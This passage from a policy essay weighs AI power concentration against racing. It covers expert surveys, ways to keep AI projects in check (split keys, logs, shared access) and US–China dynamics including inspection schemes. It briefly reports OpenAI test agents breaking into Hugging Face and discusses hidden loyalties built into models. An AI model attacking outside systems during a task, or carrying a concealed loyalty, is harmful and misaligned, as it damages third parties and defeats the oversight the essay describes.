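| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |

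Power centralisation ranked fourth by severity, though the top four scores are almost identical. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, and 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

The experts surveyed considered racing and power centralisation about equally dangerous. But they expected precautions to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from racing by more than half, and from centralisation by only about two fifths. One expert called centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The survey did not specify any precautions, so the experts may have had different ones in mind.

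The 18% covers more than the chance of a coup, because the category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, and a large enough financial loss would count as a catastrophe. A different group of 34 to 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject and often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. The survey is therefore better evidence that experts take both dangers seriously than of how likely either is.

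### The case for dispersed capability

Howard would rather spread powerful AI widely than entrust it to a few companies or officials. He would let people build and publish models freely but regulate how the models are used. For instance, anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety audit first. He argues that because most people are not criminals, far more of them would use the best models to find and fix dangers than to cause harm. His main example is open-source software, which nearly every website runs on and anyone can check for faults.

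He also thinks strict control of development would fail. A model is a file that thieves can copy, and people could train new ones by linking their home computers over the internet. To stop them, a government would have to monitor everyone's computers, which would itself be a huge concentration of power.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) similarly argues that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) objects that keeping AI in a few trusted hands makes society depend on those few never failing. It favours putting more effort into defences that work no matter who has the technology, such as better cybersecurity.

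The attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, not from a product on sale. This has since weakened one of Howard's premises, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

A broader objection is that dispersal also spreads the means of mass harm. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one determined person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. For example, someone who wanted to release a deadly virus used to need the help of biologists, who might refuse or call the police. AI makes coups easier in the same way, by replacing people who might refuse to help.

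Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to attempt mass murder. If 1,000 people have unrestricted access, there is about a 0.1% chance that the group includes such a person. If 10 million people have access, it probably includes about ten. Restricting access to 1,000 people makes such an attack much less likely, but the group would include the leaders best placed to abuse political power, and people willing to do that are surely more common than one in a million. Which is safer therefore depends on whether everyone else could stop the ten attackers. That may be possible if they exploit a software flaw that programmers can quickly repair, but it is much less likely if they release a virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

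Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts that dispersing control has to be made safe. He would combine it with d/acc, his strategy of developing defensive technology faster, according to CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*. Examples include air filters that remove germs and software that programmers can prove free of certain faults. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes his proposal to build products that work with a dominant company's products without its permission, so customers can leave more easily. The d/acc strategy depends on having the defences ready before dangerous models spread, and competing developers have little reason to wait for them.

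Supporters of central control can also reply that a market of four or five companies is already concentrated, and that each company's unelected leaders could build a hidden loyalty into their models. Open models may not change this much. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that power stays concentrated if the best private models keep their lead, or if only people with capital can profit from the open ones. They propose letting writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain jointly over its use in AI. Developers would then need the cooperation of many people again, at least as long as they needed new human data.

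The case for dispersal depends on defenders keeping up with attackers and on widely available models staying close to the best ones. The case for a central body depends on that body being able to protect its models from theft, and on outsiders being able to restrain it even after it has become the most powerful organisation in the country.

### Shared decisions and published rules

Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power. They consider such checks less reliable than competition, because a company that ignores its competitors may go out of business, while a project's leaders can drop a policy and carry on.

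One safeguard is to require several parties to approve important decisions, such as training a stronger model or changing whom it obeys. Cryptography can enforce part of this by dividing a digital key among five people so that any three can unlock a model but two cannot. If each keyholder has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is just under 1%. But the keyholders are not independent if one president appoints them all. And once they have unlocked the model, engineers who control the computers may be able to copy it.

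Keyholders from several countries would be more independent. Forethought argues for a project led by several governments partly because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. But they could enforce their veto only while they controlled something the project needed. Belfield's allied partnership would have this protection at first, through its members' hold on chipmaking, but would lose it if AI learned to design and run chip factories without them.

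A formal veto may carry little power in practice. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees prevailed because the company could not work without them. If AI had been doing their jobs, the outcome would probably have depended on who controlled the AI.

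Published rules for what models may be told to do are meant to give AI systems the reluctance of human soldiers. Anthropic has published a constitution under which its Claude models should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such a rule needs no outside enforcement as long as the model follows it. But anyone who can retrain the model can remove the rule, and safety researchers want developers to be able to correct a model that has gone wrong. A model could refuse to join a coup without resisting retraining, but the plotters could then retrain it to take part. So the rule protects the public only if people other than the plotters control the training.

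Outsiders also need to know whether the models in use follow the published rules. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, recalls criticism of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason for this, but a user who got a bad answer could not tell whether the policy had caused it. A model that only a project's own staff can use would be even harder to check.

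### Logs and expiry dates

A central project could keep a log of every training run and every instruction given to its most capable models. Leaders planning a coup would then have to leave evidence or avoid the models they needed. If the system automatically sent copies to a court and a legislative committee, the project could not destroy the evidence by deleting its own records. But logs can have gaps even when nobody is hiding anything, as METR and Redwood Research found in their review of OpenAI.

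Inspectors would need AI to read so many records, and they should get it from another developer, because a hidden loyalty in the project's own models might also affect the model looking for it. The inspectors could only raise the alarm, so police, soldiers or legislators would have to act on it. The warning would have to reach them before the project became stronger than they were, so receiving copies of the records promptly would be much more useful to inspectors than receiving an annual report.

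Expiry dates are meant to stop a temporary concentration of power from becoming permanent. Forethought suggests that the countries in an international project should agree in advance to renegotiate its rules after a set number of years, when they would know more and could use AGI to help design something better. But Forethought also assumes that the project may quickly become able to dominate everyone else. The deadline is useful only if it comes before that happens, and nobody knows when that would be.

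The consequence of missing the deadline matters as much as the date. Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which Forethought bases its suggestion, began under interim rules in 1964. These stayed in force until permanent rules replaced them in 1973, so members who liked the interim rules had no reason to hurry. Automatically ending the project's right to operate would force its leaders to seek agreement, but only if someone could make them stop. Roman dictators could traditionally hold office for no more than six months, but in 82 BC Sulla became dictator with no fixed term after his army had captured Rome.

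The US Constitution deals with this problem by barring Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so the army depends on regular votes. A legislature could control an AI project in the same way, as long as the project had no other income. If the project sold its services to the whole economy, the revenue would have to go to the treasury. Even then, the legislature would need officials who would stop the payments when it told them to.

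### Access for others, and separate users

Guaranteed access would let rivals, legislators and courts use models almost as good as the project's own. A legislature whose AI was as capable as the president's could check his claims, look for hidden loyalties and prepare for an attempt to seize power. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring a leading developer either to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more computers.

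If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold each year, the models its competitors receive will be about a year behind. If AI speeds up research until the same growth takes a month, those models will be only a month behind, but the leader will be able to do far more with a month's lead.

Once a project has shared its model weights, it cannot take them back, whereas it can cut off customers who only have ordinary access. Sharing weights is therefore one of the few safeguards that could keep working after the project stopped obeying the law. The recipients would still need enough computers to use the models, and sharing would make theft easier. Giving the weights to a few well-protected institutions, and ordinary access to many people, would be a reasonable compromise between the danger of theft and the danger of concentrated control.

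If building were separated from use, the project would train the models but not run the weapons, public services or businesses that depended on them. If the army ran its models on its own computers, for example, a project leader could not simply order the models to attack. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose something similar for AI policy as a whole, drawing on the separation of powers and federalism, but acknowledge that their proposals assume a liberal democracy whose institutions can already divide power. Separation also gives little protection against hidden loyalties, because the builder could put the same loyalty into every copy.

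Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's models were helping a coup, other suppliers' models could help resist it without waiting for a regulator to act. A single project cannot provide this safeguard, because all the models would come from the same developer.

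## How rivalry between states changes the answer

The arrangements described so far bind developers in one country or a group of allies. The most common objection to them is that China will not slow down, so restraint at home would only give China the lead. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, made a similar argument in November when he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

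The objection is much stronger against some kinds of restraint than others, because a country that is ahead can afford to lose some time.

### How much time a lead buys

If American developers have a four-month lead, Chinese developers working at their present speed will need four months to reach today's American level. American developers could stop for three months to test and repair their models and still be a month ahead. If they stopped for eight months, they would be four months behind. Working at half speed for eight months would use up the whole lead.

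These calculations assume that China doesn't react. The table adds some possible reactions and also a merger of American projects that lengthens the lead to nine months. It gives the gap in months of work at normal speed.

| What happens | Lead before the pause | After a three-month pause | After an eight-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps its present speed | 4 | 1 ahead | 4 behind |
| China works 50% faster during the pause | 4 | 0.5 behind | 8 behind |
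| China steals the best American model before the pause | 0 | 3 behind | 8 behind |
| American projects merge, and China keeps its present speed | 9 | 6 ahead | 1 ahead |
| American projects merge, and China works 50% faster during the pause | 9 | 4.5 ahead | 3 behind |

A longer lead gives a state more time for safety work, but trying to gain one can provoke rivals to react in ways that use up that time. Theft does the most damage to a short pause, so protecting the models may do more good than developing them faster.

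The table probably overstates the disadvantage of a pause if Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. Distillation can bring a developer close to the model it copies, but it is a poor way to get far ahead of that model. If American developers paused, Chinese developers who rely on distillation would have to make more of the next advances themselves.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. In January 2026 it reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. With an average lead, American developers could therefore have paused for three months and stayed ahead, but not for eight.

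Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used a different measure, votes by people who compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The best American model's lead in score over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These votes measure which answers people like and are weak evidence of whether a model can break into a computer network or do research, so a small gap in votes can coexist with a large gap in dangerous abilities.

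Both results predate the strong models that Chinese developers released in the summer of 2026 and cover only models that outsiders can use. The gap between the best internal models could be quite different, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

The gap in chips looks larger. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports, though he has an interest in saying that the restrictions work. The best American chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they have ordered few while they try to build their own. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A shortage of good chips is a better guide to how much China could speed up than to how good its models are today,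 because a developer can make up for worse chips by using more of them, at a higher cost.

### Whether a merger would calm the race

Davidson and Hadshar, who examined a merger of all Western AGI projects, think the size of the American lead is the main influence on how hard the United States races China. Speeding up American development could therefore reduce racing later, because a country with a long lead can afford to slow down when its models become dangerous.

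Merging the American AI projects might lengthen their lead over China by pooling computing power, and better security would stop China from narrowing it by stealing models. But China might merge its own projects in response, and could do so faster and more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged American project. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that a merger would probably intensify the race.

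They would change their minds if China could not respond in kind, for instance because it lacked computing power. If Bessent is right about Chinese chips, that may be the case for a few years, which strengthens the argument for a merger. But that shortage would also give China more reason to choose theft or sabotage, because neither requires it to match American computing power.

### Racing towards an expected loss

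It seems natural that two governments would stop racing if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. In his model, two identical states compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the loser of the race gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs are

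first to deploy: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares being first with being second. Each state prefers to be first whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), a threshold that does not contain *D*.

For illustration, let *V* be 100, *I* be 10, *π* be 60%, *D* be 200 and the loser's prize be zero. Deploying first is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30, and letting the rival deploy is worth −80, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the payoffs are −750 and −800, and deploying first is still better by 50.

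With these numbers, a state wants to be first once the AI is worth about 17, but expects to gain overall only if it is worth more than 150. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With the larger disaster, the region extends to 1,350, so states race at an expected loss in more cases when the disaster is worse.

Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own AI more than its rival's. In the example, if a state gives its own AI a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's a 50% chance, the advantage of going first rises from 50 to 70, or to 250 if the disaster is the larger one. An official who wants to stay ahead because they believe Chinese models are dangerous reasons in much the same way.

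The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Tan defends this assumption by saying he is describing a race already under way. But a state may think there is some chance, *q*, that its restraint will lead the rival to hold back too, and both will get 0. Waiting is then worth −80(1 − *q*) in the example, which is better than −30 if *q* is above 62.5%. With the larger disaster, *q* only has to exceed 6.25%. So the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal once one state's restraint can influence the other's. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two states choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first.

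Tan proposes sharing the prize to remove the incentive to rush. In the example, the winner would have to give the loser about 47% of AGI's value for the states to wait as long as is best for them jointly. But he assumes that the winner dominates its rival completely, and it is hard to see who would make such a winner share. His other remedy, a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system, also needs an authority above the states.

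### The Manhattan trap

People who want an American crash programme to build superintelligence usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept this belief and argue that it makes racing self-defeating, for three reasons.

If superintelligence would let America disarm China, Chinese leaders who expect to lose the race have a strong reason to attack before America finishes. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it, and rushing to build it makes losing control more likely. If they kept control, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, voters and army.

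One paper concludes that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Reliable ways to check on each other could therefore be enough to stop them from racing.

If AI gives its owner only an ordinary advantage, much of the danger of war disappears, but a few months' delay also matters much less, so the objection to restraint is weaker too. The argument for racing is strongest when a lead brings gains in intelligence-gathering or cyberattack that are important but too small to be worth a war to prevent. Many military uses of AI may well fit this description, and the case against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* is weaker for them.

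### Something to count, someone to inspect

Neither government will rely on the other's promise of a long slowdown. An agreement would have to cover something inspectors can count, give them access to it, and provide a response to cheating that is quick enough to be effective.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check that each country's own rules for frontier AI met a common standard. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, would restrict imports of advanced chips to countries that passed this check. Every chip would have a unique identity in a register, and inspectors would track it from owner to owner and make random audits.

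In some ways chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield writes that each item on the international nuclear control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies. Large training runs are also hard to hide. By 2030 the largest might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

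Inspectors could look for a secret run inside a known data centre by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with something its owner hasn't declared, and the inspectors learn nothing about the work itself. If a hidden run used 5% of a country's registered chips, and every busy chip failed the test, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, but they couldn't find chips missing from the register.

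The nuclear comparison breaks down in several places:

- The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Belfield says his proposals would be much less well motivated if better training methods replaced large computers, or if developers could spread a training run over many small sites.
- Nobody can copy uranium, but a thief can copy a model's weights and use them without ever training a frontier model.
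- The NPT lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons. It restrains everyone else, while the most important AI agreement would have to restrain those two.
- Access to foreign chips is the reward for complying, and China is trying to do without them.

The nuclear record on cheating is also mixed. Iraq signed the NPT and hid a weapons programme from inspectors until Iraq's defeat in 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto any penalty.

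Arms control between the superpowers is a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. So bitter rivals can accept permanent inspection of secret industries. But this kind of inspection would be harder to apply to AI, because inspectors can measure a missile as it leaves a plant, while a trained model can be sent out over a network.

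With no higher authority to enforce an agreement, each side can deter cheating mainly by threatening to start racing again, and the threat works only if that side discovers cheating early. If China cheated for three months while American developers stood still, a four-month American lead would shrink to one month. Inspections every six months would come too late, but they might be enough for a country with a lead of a year. Inspection therefore has to be more intrusive when the two sides are more closely matched.

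Openness can also be dangerous near the end of a race. Tan expects a state to become more cautious when inspectors confirm that its rival is far behind. But if they report that the rival is about to succeed, the losing state may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would instead sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They hope this threat will deter such bids, but a state that mistook an ordinary data centre for a breakthrough project could start a war.

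### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it in November.

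Bessent set out the agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention limiting the speed of development.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the confirmed date. But in December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, also did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

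The presidents did meet there, on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise also leaves both governments free to develop AI as fast as they like. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

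Prominent Chinese experts are no keener to slow down. Free Press Journal quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, as saying that "development is paramount." But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Such systems are similar to the self-improving AI that Amodei wants to slow. Another Chinese expert, Gong Ke, called for mandatory incident reports and wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Neither man speaks for the government, but their remarks suggest that a narrow agreement on self-improving systems would be easier to reach than a general slowdown.

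The incident channel could be useful even if the race continues. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have mistaken it for a deliberate American cyberattack. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. But OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, and Washington cannot explain an incident until it knows that an American company's agents caused it. The channel will therefore work only as well as each country's domestic rules on monitoring and reporting.

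### What survives without China

Several domestic measures don't need Chinese cooperation. Incident reporting, audits and whistleblower protection take little time from development. Strong security helps preserve the lead over China, so people who worry mainly about China also have reason to support it. Tests before release delay sales but need not delay internal research, so they reduce the lead only slightly, though this is a weakness if the aim is to slow the race. Restricting open-weight models is an exception, because it achieves little if the same users can download an equally capable Chinese model.

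A common rule can also let a country's leading developer use more of its lead over foreign rivals. An American company one month ahead of its nearest American rival and four months ahead of China would lose first place at home after pausing alone for a month. If the law made every American developer pause for three months, their order would stay the same and the company would still be a month ahead of China. So China's refusal to cooperate limits how long a common pause can last, but it doesn't make a short one pointless. An enforceable pacing agreement among American companies would have the same advantage and limit.

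A country acting alone would find long or repeated delays much harder to sustain. Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help build the next one. A four-month lead would cover one such wait. With two generations of models a year, though, the waits could use up four to six months of lead every year if developers could do no useful work on the next model in the meantime. The milder of the two speed limits in Gan's model delays the end of the takeoff period by a year. A country could keep to such a limit alone only if it had a very long lead or was willing to fall behind. Otherwise, these limits need inspection in both countries.

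A single national project can begin without foreign cooperation, and its supporters often cite foreign rivalry as the reason for it. But a longer lead over China makes people safer only if the project's leaders later use it to proceed more cautiously, and only if China hasn't caught up by then. If China responds with an equally effective project, both countries will have taken on the danger of concentrated power, and the gap between them may be no wider than before.
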